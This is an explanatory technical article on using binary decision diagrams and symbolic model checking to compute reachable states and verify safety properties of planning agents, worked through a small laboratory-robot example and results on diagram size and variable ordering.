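# Binary decision diagrams and other compact representations of reachable states for verifying planning agents

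## The question an auditor asks about a planning agent

An auditor may want to know whether a planning agent, a program that chooses actions to reach a goal, can ever end up in a dangerous situation. To find out, the auditor can compute every situation the agent's plan can lead to and check whether any are dangerous. There are usually far too many to list, so the auditor needs a compressed representation. One is the binary decision diagram, a graph that stores a set of combinations of yes/no values, often in far less space than a list would take. Engineers adopted these diagrams to check computer hardware, and the same method works on planning agents.

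A *state* is one complete assignment of values to the variables that describe the agent and its surroundings. The *world model* describes how actions change the state; people may have written it, or a program may have learned it from data. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, and a fixed plan is a simple case of one. The *transition relation* is the set of pairs (state, next state) that the model allows in one step. The *closed-loop system* is the world model restricted to the actions that the policy chooses. Its *reachable set* contains all states that can occur after any number of steps from the allowed starting states.

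A *safety property* specifies a set of unsafe states that the system must never reach. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, write it as a pair of conditions, one for the starting states and one for the unsafe states. A policy is safe if no run of the closed-loop system leads from a starting state to an unsafe one. The auditor therefore asks whether the sets of reachable and unsafe states overlap.

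An auditor can answer this question automatically with *model checking*. Katoen (2013), in *Introduction to Model Checking*, defines it as a technique that systematically checks whether a formal property holds in a finite-state model. If the property fails, the tool returns a counterexample, which for a safety property is a run from a starting state to an unsafe one.

### A robot with eight states

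Suppose three bits describe a laboratory robot: r is 1 when the robot is in the lab, h is 1 when it is holding a vial, and d is 1 when the door is open. We write states in the order r, h, d, so 101 means the robot is in the lab with empty hands and the door is open. The robot can open the door, close it, enter the lab, leave, or take a vial. It can enter or leave only when the door is open, and can take a vial only when r=1 and h=0. The robot starts in 000. The unsafe state is 011, in which the robot is outside the lab holding a vial and the door is open.

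The policy opens the door, enters, takes the vial and closes the door. In every other state it does nothing, so the state does not change.

| State | Situation | Policy's action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | outside, no vial, door closed | open | 001 |
| 001 | outside, no vial, door open | enter | 101 |
| 101 | in the lab, no vial, door open | take | 111 |
| 111 | in the lab, vial, door open | close | 110 |
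| 110 | in the lab, vial, door closed | nothing | 110 |
| 100 | in the lab, no vial, door closed | nothing | 100 |
| 010 | outside, vial, door closed | nothing | 010 |
| 011 | outside, vial, door open (unsafe) | nothing | 011 |

The robot starts in 000, moves through 001, 101 and 111, and then stays in 110 forever. The unsafe state is not one of these five, so the policy is safe.

Checking the world model alone would have given a different answer. If the robot could take any action at any time, all eight states would be reachable, and it could reach the unsafe one in four actions: open, enter, take, leave. Fixing the policy and the start also reduces the computation, in this example from eight states to five. Vinzent and colleagues found in their experiments that this kind of reduction was crucial to making the method practical.

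Two similar questions are easy to confuse with the auditor's. In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, Schmalz and Jain (2026) ask whether a given *state* is safe, meaning that some policy avoids failure from there. State 111 is safe in this sense because the robot can close the door. A policy that chooses to leave in 111 is still unsafe, and Schmalz and Jain call that choice a fault because it can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one.

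The other neighbour concerns single decisions. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, which covers policies that neural networks learn by trial and error, distinguish step-wise checks from multi-step ones. A step-wise check asks whether the policy picks a bad action in some small region of states, and ignores what happens afterwards. Their example is a mobile robot that must never choose "forward" with an obstacle directly ahead. Tools for such checks are more mature and scale better, and they answer less. For the laboratory robot one might forbid leaving with a vial in hand. There is a second way into 011, though, which is to open the door in state 010. Whether that matters depends on whether the robot can get to 010 without having passed through 011 already, and no inspection of one decision at a time will settle it.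 (From the start 000 it can't, because leaving needs an open door.)

Safety is also a fairly weak requirement, since a robot that never moves from 000 passes the check. Katoen describes safety as the requirement that something bad never happens, and he lists separately the requirement that something good eventually happens.

### What test runs can establish

An auditor could instead run the agent many times and watch. A single run that passes through 011 would prove the policy unsafe, but a thousand runs that avoid 011 would not prove it safe. Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2^54 possible pairs of inputs, at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, would have taken more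 than 10,000 years. A chip doing a billion multiplications a second would now finish in about seven months, but adding ten bits to each factor would multiply the work by about a million.

Dijkstra concluded that a mechanism treated as a black box can only be sampled, so a convincing demonstration of correctness has to take its inner structure into account. An auditor therefore needs the policy and the world model in a form that a program can analyse, because permission to run the agent only allows sampling.

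If each test run fails independently with probability p, then n runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of a clean record falls below 5% only after about 3/p runs. Katoen cites an estimate that the division fault found in Intel's Pentium processor in 1994 affected one in 9 billion divisions of random numbers. By the formula, a test of a million random divisions would have had a 99.99% chance of missing it, and a tester would have needed about 27 billion for a 95% chance of finding it. Katoen puts Intel's loss at roughly $500 million.

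Even this arithmetic overstates what testing can show, because it assumes that each test case comes up as often as it will in use. That is hard to arrange with an agent because, as Marzari and colleagues point out, a policy affects which states it later encounters, and some failures appear only after long runs.

A fault that depends on unlucky timing can stay hidden just as easily as a rare one. Katoen gives a program of three processes that share a number x. The first adds 1 whenever x is below 200, the second subtracts 1 whenever x is above 0, and the third resets x to 0 whenever it equals 200. In most runs x would stay between 0 and 200, but it can reach −1 if testing x and changing x are separate steps. The second process can test x when it is 200, the third can then reset x to 0, and the second can then subtract 1. To be a "complete assignment", a state of this program must therefore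 include how far each process has got as well as the value of x, since what happens next depends on both.

Testers can do better than random sampling. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes methods that treat test cases as a population, recombine and mutate them, and keep the most promising for the next round. These methods can be good at finding failures, but if a search finds none before its budget runs out, the untested cases could still contain some. The word "verified" can also mislead, because the review classes statistical model checking as formal verification, although that method simulates samples and yields an estimate with an error attached. An auditor who reads that a policy has been "verified" should ask whether the result was a proof or an estimate.

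Dijkstra's rule has an exception that covers the robot. If there are few enough possible inputs, trying them all is a proof, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes. With one starting state and one outcome per action, the robot has only one possible run, so a tester who watches it until the state stops changing has seen everything the model allows. Trying every run would quickly become impractical if each action could have two outcomes, because the number of different runs could double at every step.

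Model checking avoids this explosion in the number of runs by keeping track of states instead. Schmalz and Jain construct a family of tasks with only 2d + 2 states but 2^d paths from the first state to the last. For d = 30, there are more than a billion paths through 62 states. An algorithm that recognises states it has already processed has little work to do, while one that follows every path separately takes exponential time. They prove that TarjanSafe, an earlier algorithm that does well on standard benchmarks, takes exponential time on these tasks.

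### Why a list of states is not enough

The simplest exhaustive check keeps a list of the states found so far, adds their successors, and stops when it finds no new ones. This method is correct and is the right choice for small systems, but n yes/no variables give 2^n states. With 100 variables, that is about 1.27 × 10^30 states, which would take about 40 trillion years to examine at a billion states per second.

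A hundred bits is a reasonable size for a description of an agent. Variables with more than two values need several bits each. A battery gauge running from 0 to 100 takes seven, and a position on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells takes twenty. Each additional machine or person in the scene adds more bits.

Fixing the policy helps less than the robot example suggests, because an auditor will rarely want to assume a single starting state. If the agent may start in any of 2^60 states, the reachable set has at least 2^60 members whatever the policy does. Schmalz and Jain observe that verifying a policy means at least showing that each state it can visit is not a failure. This requirement is unavoidable, but a verifier can meet it by checking a great many states in one operation.

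Memory is, in principle, less of a problem than time. *Reactive Policies with Planning for Action Languages* (2016) shows that, for the systems it studies, deciding whether a state is reachable takes an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the description. The proof uses a machine that guesses a run step by step, so it never has to store the reachable set. Such a result gives no useful limit on how long the decision takes.

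Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, reported that methods which listed states explicitly had reached at most 10^8 reachable states. By compressing the set of states with binary decision diagrams, they verified models with more than 10^20. They added that the diagrams do not prevent the explosion in every case. They attributed the successes to the regular structure that systems with many components often have, which a table of states cannot exploit. Chaki and Gurfinkel (2018), in *BDD-Based Symbolic Model Checking*, also credit the diagrams with enlarging the state spaces that model checkers could explore by several orders of magnitude.

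### A set of states is a Boolean function

The compression works by representing a set of robot states as a Boolean function, which takes yes/no inputs and returns true or false. Each set has exactly one function of r, h and d that is true for the states in the set and false for all others. Each such function also defines a set, so a compact way of writing the function is a compact way of storing the set.

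The unsafe set contains only 011, and its function is

U = (not r) and h and d.

The five visited states have the function

V = ((not r) and (not h)) or (r and (h or d)).

The first half of V covers 000 and 001, the second half 101, 110 and 111.

Operations on sets become operations on functions. A state lies in both of two sets exactly when both functions are true on it, so intersection is "and". It lies in at least one of them when at least one function is true, so union is "or". Complement is "not". The auditor's question becomes whether "V and U" is true anywhere. U is true only when r = 0 and h = 1. The first half of V requires h = 0 and the second half requires r = 1, so "V and U" is false on every input. This shows that the intersection is empty and the policy is safe, without checking the states one by one.

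The transition relation can be represented the same way. It is a set of pairs of states, so it is a function of six bits, three for the current state and three for the next. For the robot's closed-loop system, this function is true for eight of the 64 combinations, one for each row of the table above.

*Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011) gives an example in which the task is to defuse a bomb without leaving a toilet clogged. The formula "not defused" represents all four starting states, and "defused and not clogged" represents the two goal states. According to the paper, the approach is efficient mainly because the size of a set's representation does not depend directly on the number of states in the set. For example, with 100 variables, the set of states in which the first variable is true has 2^99 members, but its formula is just that variable.

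A drawback of ordinary formulas is that many of them can describe the same set. For example, "Not (((not r) and h) or (r and (not h) and (not d)))" looks nothing like V but describes the same five states. Detecting when a search for reachable states has stopped finding new ones requires checking whether two descriptions stand for the same set. Binary decision diagrams make this comparison immediate because they are *canonical*, meaning that each set has exactly one diagram once the order in which the variables are tested is fixed.

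### The model and the world

The results above are about a model, and they apply to the real system only if each real starting situation corresponds to a starting state in the model and each step that the real agent and its surroundings can take corresponds to a pair in the closed-loop transition relation. The real system then starts inside the computed reachable set and never leaves it. If the model also allows behavior that cannot really happen, a verdict of "safe" still holds, but the analysis may report violations that could never occur. If the model omits behavior that can happen, the verdict does not cover that behavior. Marzari and colleagues attach the same condition to multi-step checks, which require dynamics that are known or that the analyst can approximate conservatively.

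Suppose someone in the lab can bump the robot back through the doorway after it takes the vial and before it closes the door. This is a real step from 111 to 011, but the table has no row for it, because the table's author didn't include it or the data behind the table didn't contain it. The proof that V and U have no state in common is still correct, but the robot can end up outside with the vial and the door open.

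## How a binary decision diagram stores a set of states

A binary decision diagram stores a set of states as a graph of yes/no tests. To check whether a state is in the set, a program starts at the top node and reads the state's value for the variable tested there. It follows one branch if the value is 0 and the other if it is 1, and repeats this at each node until it reaches one of two end points, "yes" or "no". No path tests a variable twice, so a lookup takes at most as many steps as there are variables, however many states the set contains.

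The idea is older than its use in verification. In *Representation of Switching Circuits by Binary-Decision Programs* (1959), C. Y. Lee proposed programs made of such tests as an alternative to describing circuits with Boolean algebra. In *Binary Decision Diagrams*, Akers (1978) used the graphs to analyse and test digital functions. In these early forms, one function could have many different diagrams. In *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*, Bryant (1986) required every path to test the variables in the same order and gave efficient algorithms for combining the resulting diagrams. The ordering also makes the diagrams canonical. In *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, Bryant (1992) credits Fortune, Hopcroft and Schmidt with recognising this first, in 1978.

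### Building the robot's diagram

Any Boolean function f can be split on one of its variables, x. Let f0 be what remains of f when x is 0, and f1 what remains when x is 1. Then

f = ((not x) and f0) or (x and f1).

A node in the diagram represents this formula as a graph. The node tests x, its 0-branch leads to a diagram for f0, and its 1-branch leads to a diagram for f1.

For the laboratory robot, V is the function that is true for exactly the five visited states, 000, 001, 101, 110 and 111. With the variables in the order r (in the lab), h (holding a vial), d (door open), V reduces to "not h" when r is 0 and to "h or d" when r is 1. Splitting both of these on h and then on d produces a tree with seven tests and eight end points, one for each possible state, so it is not yet more compact than a truth table.

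Two rules shrink the tree:

- Drop a test if both of its branches lead to the same node, because the outcome of the test makes no difference.
- Merge two nodes if they test the same variable and have the same 0-branch and the same 1-branch. End points with the same label merge too.

In the robot's tree, the eight end points merge into two. Above them are four tests of d, one for each combination of r and h, and in three of these the door makes no difference. For example, the robot visits both 110 and 111, so once r and h are both 1 the answer is "yes" either way. The door matters only when the robot is in the lab with empty hands, because it visits 101 and never 100. Dropping the three useless tests leaves four decision nodes:

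| Node | Variable it tests | 0-branch | 1-branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (top) | r | B | C |
| B | h | yes | no |
| C | h | D | yes |
| D | d | no | yes |

A lookup of 110 goes from A to C and then to "yes", without testing the door. A lookup of the unsafe state 011 goes from A to B and then to "no".

For a set as small as V, the diagram takes more memory than the truth table. The table fits into eight bits, while each node of the diagram has to hold a variable and two pointers. *Efficient Implementation of a BDD Package* (Brace, Rudell and Bryant, 1990) reports about 22 bytes per node for its software, so V would take 88 bytes instead of one. With more variables, the diagram is smaller than the table if the set is regular enough. For example, the set of all 100-bit states with an odd number of 1s has 2^99 members, but by Bryant's formula its diagram has 201 nodes, counting the end points.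 For some other sets, the diagram grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### Why each set has only one diagram

A diagram is reduced when neither rule applies to it. Once the ordering is fixed, each function has exactly one reduced diagram. The proof is by induction on the number of variables and follows Somenzi's in *Binary Decision Diagrams*.

With no variables, the only functions are the constants "yes" and "no". There is nothing to test, so the diagram for each is a single end point.

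Now suppose that every function of n − 1 variables has exactly one reduced diagram, and add a variable x at the start of the ordering. Splitting any function f of these n variables on x gives two functions, f0 and f1, that don't involve x. By assumption, each has exactly one reduced diagram.

If f0 and f1 are the same function, then f does not depend on x. A diagram for f that tested x would test it at the top, and both branches would lead to the only diagram for f0. The first rule forbids such a test, so the only diagram for f is the diagram for f0.

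If f0 and f1 differ, f depends on x, so the diagram for f must test x. The test is at the top because x comes first in the ordering. Its branches must lead to the one diagram for f0 and the one diagram for f1, and the second rule allows only one node with this variable and these branches. So f again has exactly one diagram, which completes the induction.

Bryant also proves that the reduced diagram is the smallest possible for its variable ordering. Changing the ordering generally changes the diagram for the same set. For instance, if the robot's variables are ordered d, r, h, the diagram for V has five decision nodes instead of four.

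### Comparing two sets by their addresses

Programs start from diagrams for single variables and combine them, keeping every result reduced. This avoids building and then shrinking the full tree, which would have 2^100 end points for 100 variables. The software that Brace and colleagues describe keeps diagrams reduced by using a table of all existing nodes, which they call the unique table.

Suppose an operation needs a node that tests x, with a 0-branch to L and a 1-branch to H. If L and H are the same node, the program applies the first rule and returns that node. Otherwise it looks up the triple (x, L, H) in the table. If it finds an entry, it applies the second rule and returns the existing node. If it doesn't, it creates a new node. Each step takes roughly constant time.

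All the sets in a computation share this table. The robot's unsafe set, U = (not r) and h and d, has three decision nodes, and the lowest is node D, which is already in the table above. Equal sets share every node, so they have the same top node. A program that builds the diagram for "not (((not r) and h) or (r and (not h) and (not d)))", the other formula for V, therefore finishes at node A. It can check that the two formulas agree by comparing two memory addresses, which takes the same time whatever the size of the diagram.

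This test is valid only if both diagrams use the same ordering, which the proof of uniqueness depends on, and the same encoding, so that each bit has the same meaning in both. Suppose one team writes d = 1 for an open door and another team writes d = 1 for a closed one. The first team's diagram for "the door is open" is then identical to the second team's diagram for "the door is closed", and the two sets would pass the test as equal even though they have no state in common.

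Unused codes can cause the opposite error. A battery gauge from 0 to 100 needs seven bits, which have 128 combinations, so 27 of them mean nothing. Two sets, with functions f and g, might agree on every real gauge reading and still have different diagrams because they differ on code 115. Bryant's remedy is to build the function "f and g agree, or the code is meaningless" and check that it is the constant "yes".

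Finally, both diagrams must be in the same node table, because addresses from two separate programs can't be meaningfully compared. If a developer sends an auditor a diagram in a file, the auditor can load it into their own table, or walk through both graphs together and match top node with top node, 0-branch with 0-branch and so on. The walk takes time proportional to the size of the diagrams, which is slower than comparing addresses but still fast.

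Ordinary formulas have no such shortcut. A single state on which two formulas disagree proves that they are not equivalent, and the disagreement can be checked quickly. Showing that no such state exists is much harder. The equivalence problem for Boolean formulas is coNP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

Binary decision diagrams move this difficulty to an earlier stage, because building the diagram from a formula can take exponential time and memory. By the time an auditor has both diagrams, the hard part is done. Somenzi names canonicity as the main reason these diagrams are less concise than circuits. Other compressed forms make different trade-offs between canonicity and size.

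### Combining two diagrams

Intersection and union use the same split as the diagram itself. Let x be the earliest variable that either f or g tests. Then

f and g = ((not x) and (f0 and g0)) or (x and (f1 and g1)).

The program combines the two 0-branches, then the two 1-branches, and gets from the table a node that tests x and leads to these two results. If only one of the diagrams tests x, the program uses the other unchanged in both combinations. The recursion stops when the result is already determined, for example when one side of an "and" is "no". Using "or" instead of "and" gives the union.

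The robot's safety check, "V and U", takes few steps. Both top nodes test r. On the 1-branch, U is "no", so the result is "no". On the 0-branch, the program combines node B ("not h") with the part of U that requires h and d. Both test h. If h is 0, the part of U is "no", and if h is 1, node B is "no". Both branches of the new node would lead to "no", so the first rule drops it. The rule then drops the top node for the same reason, leaving only the end point "no", which is the diagram for the empty set.

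For larger diagrams, the program also has to record which pairs of nodes it has already combined. Many paths can lead to the same pair, and without a record the number of calls would grow exponentially with the number of variables. With a record, the program handles each pair once, so the time and the size of the result are at most proportional to the product of the two diagrams' sizes. If f has 1,000 nodes and g has 2,000, there are at most two million pairs. Bryant found that 40% to 50% of lookups in the record succeeded, and each success can save many further calls.

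Results can come close to this limit. Bryant constructs pairs of functions whose union needs half as many nodes as the product of the two diagrams' sizes. For example, his formula covers a case where two diagrams with 2,048 nodes each combine into one with 2,097,152. He conjectured, though, that the operation has to be slow only when the result is large, and that a refined algorithm could always run in time proportional to the total size of the inputs and the result.

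This turned out to be false for his algorithm and those based on it. Yoshinaka, Kawahara and colleagues (2012), in *Counterexamples to the Long-standing Conjecture on the Complexity of BDD Binary Operations*, construct pairs of large diagrams whose intersection is empty, and show that computing this one-node result still takes time proportional to the product of the two diagrams' sizes. With two diagrams of 131,072 nodes each, two software packages took 621 and 393 seconds to find that the intersection was empty. An auditor's safety check has the same form, since it intersects two sets to confirm that they have no states in common. Yoshinaka and colleagues add that their examples are artificial, use a poor ordering and would rarely come up in practice, where they think the conjecture is still a good guide to running time.

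Practical software also relaxes the limit on purpose. Brace and colleagues let new entries in the record of finished pairs overwrite old ones, which saves memory but sometimes makes the program repeat work. On their 12 test circuits, it made 16% more calls and took 6% more time. In theory, the worst case becomes exponential if every entry lands in the same slot. The results are still correct, because overwriting affects only the record of past work, not the node table.

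### Complement, emptiness and counting

To form the complement of a set, a program can swap the two end points, in time proportional to the size of the diagram. Most packages instead put a mark on a branch that means "take the opposite of what follows". A set and its complement then share all their nodes, and forming the complement takes constant time. Unrestricted marks would spoil canonicity, so a package allows them only in certain places, for example on 0-branches but never on 1-branches. Brace and colleagues found that the marks made the diagrams only 7% smaller but cut the total running time almost by half.

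Checking whether a set is empty means checking whether its diagram is the end point "no". If it is anything else, the program can quickly find a member. Every decision node in a reduced diagram has some path to "yes", since otherwise it would represent the empty set and the rules would have replaced it by "no". The program therefore walks downwards, avoids any branch that leads directly to "no", and has a complete state after at most n steps. When a safety check fails, this produces an unsafe state that the agent can reach. (Explaining how the agent gets there takes more work.)

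Listing all the members is a different matter, because a small diagram can stand for an astronomically long list. Counting them is easy, however. Working from the bottom up, the program gives each node the number of ways to reach "yes" from there:

count = count(0-branch) × 2^j + count(1-branch) × 2^k,

where j and k are the numbers of variables that the two branches skip. The end points count as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A skipped variable doubles the number because it can take either value. If the top node skips variables at the beginning of the ordering, each of these doubles the total as well.

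For the robot, the count at D is 1. The count at B is 2, because its 0-branch goes to "yes" and skips the door. C gets 1 from its path through D and 2 from its direct branch to "yes", for a total of 3. The count at A is 2 + 3 = 5, which is correct. The formula Bryant originally printed had exponents that were too high by one and would have given 24 for this set, although only eight states exist. Adnan Darwiche pointed out the mistake in 2001, fifteen years after publication.

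An auditor can use the count to see how much of the state space an agent can reach. Each state counts once, however often the agent is in it, so the count does not show how frequently any state occurs.

### Removing a variable

Sometimes a variable is irrelevant to a question, or has done its job in an intermediate step. *Existential quantification* removes it. The function "there is an x such that f" is true if f is true for at least one value of x, so

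(there is an x such that f) = f0 or f1.

Suppose the auditor wants to know which combinations of place and cargo occur, regardless of whether the door is open. With the door closed, the robot's set contains "outside, no vial" and "in the lab, vial". With the door open, it contains those two and "in the lab, no vial". The union is "r or (not h)", whose diagram has two decision nodes where V had four. The union no longer shows which door positions each combination occurs with. Read as a set of three-bit states, it has six members, because it includes 100 as well as 101, although the robot never visits 100.

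A program needs this operation to compute a set of next states, because it has to remove the variables for the current state after applying the transition relation. Removing one variable takes time at most proportional to the square of the diagram's size, because the program combines f0 and f1 with "or", and neither is larger than f.

Removing a variable can make a diagram much larger. For example, we can join Bryant's two diagrams of 2,048 nodes each under a new variable s, so that s = 0 leads to one and s = 1 leads to the other. The joined diagram has 4,095 nodes. Removing s leaves the union of the two original diagrams, which has more than two million nodes, about 500 times as many.

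If a program removes several variables in a row, the limit on the diagram's size is squared each time. A diagram with m nodes could have on the order of m^2 after one removal, m^4 after two and m^8 after three. Real diagrams usually stay far below this limit, and they must eventually shrink as variables run out, but an intermediate diagram can exhaust the memory first. Some other operations may also be slow. NTT, the Japanese telecommunications company, says its researchers have proved that some operations on these diagrams take exponential time in the worst case, although textbooks had suggested that polynomial time might be enough.

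### What an auditor can do with equality

A program uses the equality test to detect when its search for reachable states has finished. For the robot, the fourth round completes the set V, so it returns node A. The fifth round returns node A again, and the program stops. If the sets were stored as ordinary formulas, the equality test at the end of each round would be a coNP-complete problem.

Testing whether two sets are equal is also useful when a developer updates an agent. If the old and new versions have the same reachable set, every safety verdict about the old version still holds for the new one, as long as both analyses start from an accurate world model. The auditor does not have to repeat the safety check for each unsafe set.

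The two versions may still behave differently. Suppose an update makes the robot open the door again in state 110, where it previously did nothing. The robot now alternates between 110 and 111 forever. Its reachable set is still V, so the comparison shows no change. This is correct for safety, but the robot no longer stops after finishing its task.

When the sets differ, the diagrams also show where. Suppose the update instead makes the robot leave the door open in 111, so the robot never reaches 110. If V′ is the new reachable set, "V and not V′" contains only 110, and "V′ and not V" is empty, so the new version reaches no new states. If one version has an extra variable, such as a low-battery flag, the auditor can first remove it by quantification and then compare the versions on the variables they share.

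Engineers have long compared designs with specifications in this way. Bryant built one set of functions from the circuit diagram of a 64-bit arithmetic unit and another from its specification, then checked that the two sets were equal. The unit has about 2.2 × 10^40 possible inputs. The largest decision diagram had 2,897 nodes, and the whole job took 96 minutes on a computer that ran about a million instructions per second.

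For a planning agent, the specification is more often a set of permitted states, and equality is then too strict a test. Suppose the laboratory forbids the robot to be outside with a vial, whether or not the door is open. The permitted set P is "r or (not h)", with six states. V and P differ because the robot is allowed to be in state 100 but never goes there, yet the robot still complies. The right test is whether V is a subset of P, which is true exactly when "V and not P" is empty. Brace and colleagues give a faster version of this test for when only a yes or no is needed. It builds no new nodes and stops as soon as the answer is known to be no.

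## How large the diagrams become

The size of a diagram depends on how much the results of earlier tests matter for later ones. After a lookup reads the first few variables of a state, a function of the unread variables remains. Different values of the first variables lead to the same node if they leave the same function. The number of nodes that test a variable equals the number of different functions that can remain when the lookup reaches that variable, counting only functions whose value depends on it (Bollig 2010, *Symbolic OBDD-Based Reachability Analysis Needs Exponential Space*).

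The robot's diagram for V, with the ordering r, h, d, follows this rule. Nothing comes before r, so one node tests it. Fixing r leaves either "not h" or "h or d", and both depend on h, so two nodes test h. The four combinations of r and h leave "yes", "no", "d" and "yes". Only "d" depends on the door, so one node tests d, for a total of four nodes. By the same count, the ordering d, r, h needs five: one for d, two for r and two for h.

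### Most sets have no small diagram

Twenty yes/no variables have 2^20 = 1,048,576 states. A set can include or leave out each state, so there are 2^1,048,576 different sets. Each decision node in a diagram can be described by its variable, which takes 5 bits, and the addresses of its two successors, which take 15 bits each. At 35 bits per node, 17,000 nodes take 595,000 bits, so there are at most 2^595,000 diagrams with 17,000 or fewer decision nodes, even counting every variable ordering. Therefore, fewer than one in 2^450,000 sets has a diagram this small.

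The same argument works for any number of variables n. Writing down a diagram with s nodes takes about s × (2 log₂ s + log₂ n) bits. Identifying one set of states among all possible sets takes 2^n bits. Almost every set therefore needs a diagram with at least about 2^n/(2n) nodes, which is about 6 × 10^27 for 100 variables.

This argument applies to every other form of compression too, because there are fewer short descriptions than sets to describe. Decision diagrams are useful only because the sets that people want to store are far from random. Chan, Anderson and colleagues observe in *Improving Efficiency of Symbolic Model Checking for State-Based System Requirements* that the obstacle to analysis is now the size of the diagrams, which depends on the structure of the system, rather than the number of reachable states.

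Symmetric functions are one kind of function whose diagrams stay small. A function is *symmetric* if its value depends only on how many of its variables are 1, as in "at most ten of the hundred doors are open". When a lookup reaches the i-th variable, the diagram only has to distinguish how many of the i − 1 earlier variables were 1. That count has i possible values, so at most i nodes test the i-th variable. Adding these up over all n variables gives at most n(n + 1)/2 decision nodes, so the diagram's size is O(n²), meaning that it grows no faster than the square of n. This limit holds for every variable ordering, and for 100 variables it is 5,050 decision nodes. Some symmetric functions need far fewer. For 100 variables, the set of states with an odd number of 1s needs only 201 nodes, including the two end points, because the diagram only has to track whether the count so far is odd or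 even.

### The order of the variables

For many other functions, the ordering decides whether a diagram is usable at all. Suppose a building has n automatic doors. Let x1 mean that door 1 is closing and y1 that someone is standing in its doorway, and so on for the other doors. The unsafe states are those in which some door is closing on someone:

(x1 and y1) or (x2 and y2) or … or (xn and yn).

*On the Complexity of BDDs for State Space Search* (Edelkamp and Kissmann, 2011) gives the size of this function's diagram under two orderings. With n doors, the diagram has 2n + 2 nodes, counting the two end points, if each door's variables are next to each other, as in x1, y1, x2, y2. It has 2^(n+1) nodes if all the x variables come before all the y variables. For 20 doors, the first ordering gives 42 nodes and the second gives 2,097,152.

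The counting rule explains the gap. With the paired ordering, a lookup that has finished with door 1 has either found an accident, so the answer is "yes", or has the same question left to answer about the remaining doors, so one node per variable is enough. With the separated ordering, the lookup checks which doors are closing before it checks any doorway for people. Each of the 2^n combinations of closing doors leaves a different question about the doorways, so the x variables need a full binary tree of 2^n − 1 nodes, and the y variables need another 2^n − 1. At 22 bytes per node, the separated diagram for 20 doors takes about 46 megabytes, which is still manageable. For 40 doors, it would take about 48 terabytes, while the paired diagram would take less than two kilobytes.

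Transition relations have the same problem, because most actions leave most variables unchanged. The condition "every variable keeps its value" compares each current variable with its next-state copy. For 20 variables, it takes 60 decision nodes if each variable is next to its copy, and more than three million if all the current variables come before all the copies. Programs therefore usually interleave the current variables with their copies.

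Bryant compares how fast the diagrams for some common functions grow:

| Function | Good ordering | Bad ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric function of n variables | at most quadratic | at most quadratic |
| Any bit of the sum of two n-bit numbers | linear | exponential |
| Middle bits of the product of two n-bit numbers | exponential | exponential |

As with the doors, the diagram for addition stays small if the two numbers' bits are paired, starting from the lowest, because only the carry from the earlier bits matters. Multiplication has no good ordering. Bryant proved in 1986 that, when two n-bit numbers are multiplied, at least one output bit needs 2^(n/8) nodes or more under every ordering. For 64-bit numbers this lower bound is only 256 nodes, but it doubles with every eight additional bits. An auditor may run into this problem if the world model multiplies two quantities that both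 vary, such as speed and time. Multiplying by a small constant is much easier, because again only the carry matters.

### Looking for a good ordering

A hundred variables have about 9 × 10^157 orderings, too many for a program to try. There is probably no fast way to find the best one either. Edelkamp and Kissmann cite a proof by Bollig and Wegener that deciding whether some ordering gives a diagram of at most a given size is NP-complete. Sieling proved in 2002 that even approximating the best ordering is hard. For any constant c, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find an ordering whose diagram is at most c times the smallest size, unless P = NP, which most researchers think is false.

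Programs instead use rules of thumb, such as keeping related variables close together. For planning problems, Edelkamp and Kissmann's earlier *Limits and Possibilities of BDDs in State Space Search* (2008) greedily reduces the total distance in the ordering between pairs of variables where one depends on the other. This would put each door's two variables side by side if the model linked them, but might not if only the safety property did.

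A program can also improve an ordering after it has built some diagrams. The standard method is *sifting*, which Richard Rudell introduced in 1993. The program moves one variable through the ordering by repeatedly swapping it with its neighbour. It records the total size of the diagrams at each position, puts the variable back where the total was smallest, and goes on to the next variable.

Sifting is practical because swapping two neighbouring variables changes only the nodes that test them. This follows from the counting rule, since the number of nodes that test a variable depends on which variables come before it, but not on their order. A pass over 100 variables takes at most about 20,000 swaps.

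With 20 doors in the separated ordering, moving y1 up to just below x1 reduces the diagram from 2,097,152 nodes to 1,048,578. Doing the same for the other doors roughly halves the diagram each time at first and eventually leaves 42 nodes. Sifting doesn't always shrink a diagram this much. It moves one variable at a time, so it can get stuck when only moving a whole group would help. It also requires the initial diagrams to fit in memory.

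Bryant notes that the variable ordering does not affect the correctness of the results. An auditor can therefore let the software reorder the variables freely, as long as it does so for all the diagrams in the node table together. If a check runs out of memory, that is not evidence that the agent is safe or unsafe, because the check might have finished with another ordering.

### When a system's wiring limits the size

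Sometimes an engineer can tell from the layout of a circuit that its function has a small diagram. Bryant describes a bound that Berman found and McMillan extended. Arrange the circuit's blocks in a line with the output at the end. Let f be the largest number of wires that cross any point of the line towards the output, and r the largest number that cross any point in the other direction. For a circuit with n inputs, some ordering then gives a diagram with at most

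n × 2^(f × 2^r)

nodes.

If no wires run backwards, r is 0 and the bound is n × 2^f. Once a lookup has read the inputs up to some point on the line, those inputs can affect the rest of the circuit only through the f wires that cross that point. These wires have 2^f combinations of values, so at most 2^f different functions can remain. Bryant's adder circuit has f = 3, so its diagram has at most 8n nodes.

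Wires that run backwards make the bound much worse. The early part of the circuit then responds to signals from the later part, so describing its effect takes a table that lists the forward signals for each combination of backward signals. With f forward wires and r backward wires, there are 2^(f × 2^r) possible tables. One of Bryant's examples is a ring-shaped circuit that detects two 1s within a fixed distance of each other. For a distance of eight, f is 5 and r is 3. The bound still grows only linearly with the number of inputs, but it allows 2^40 nodes per input, which is too many for the bound to be useful in practice.

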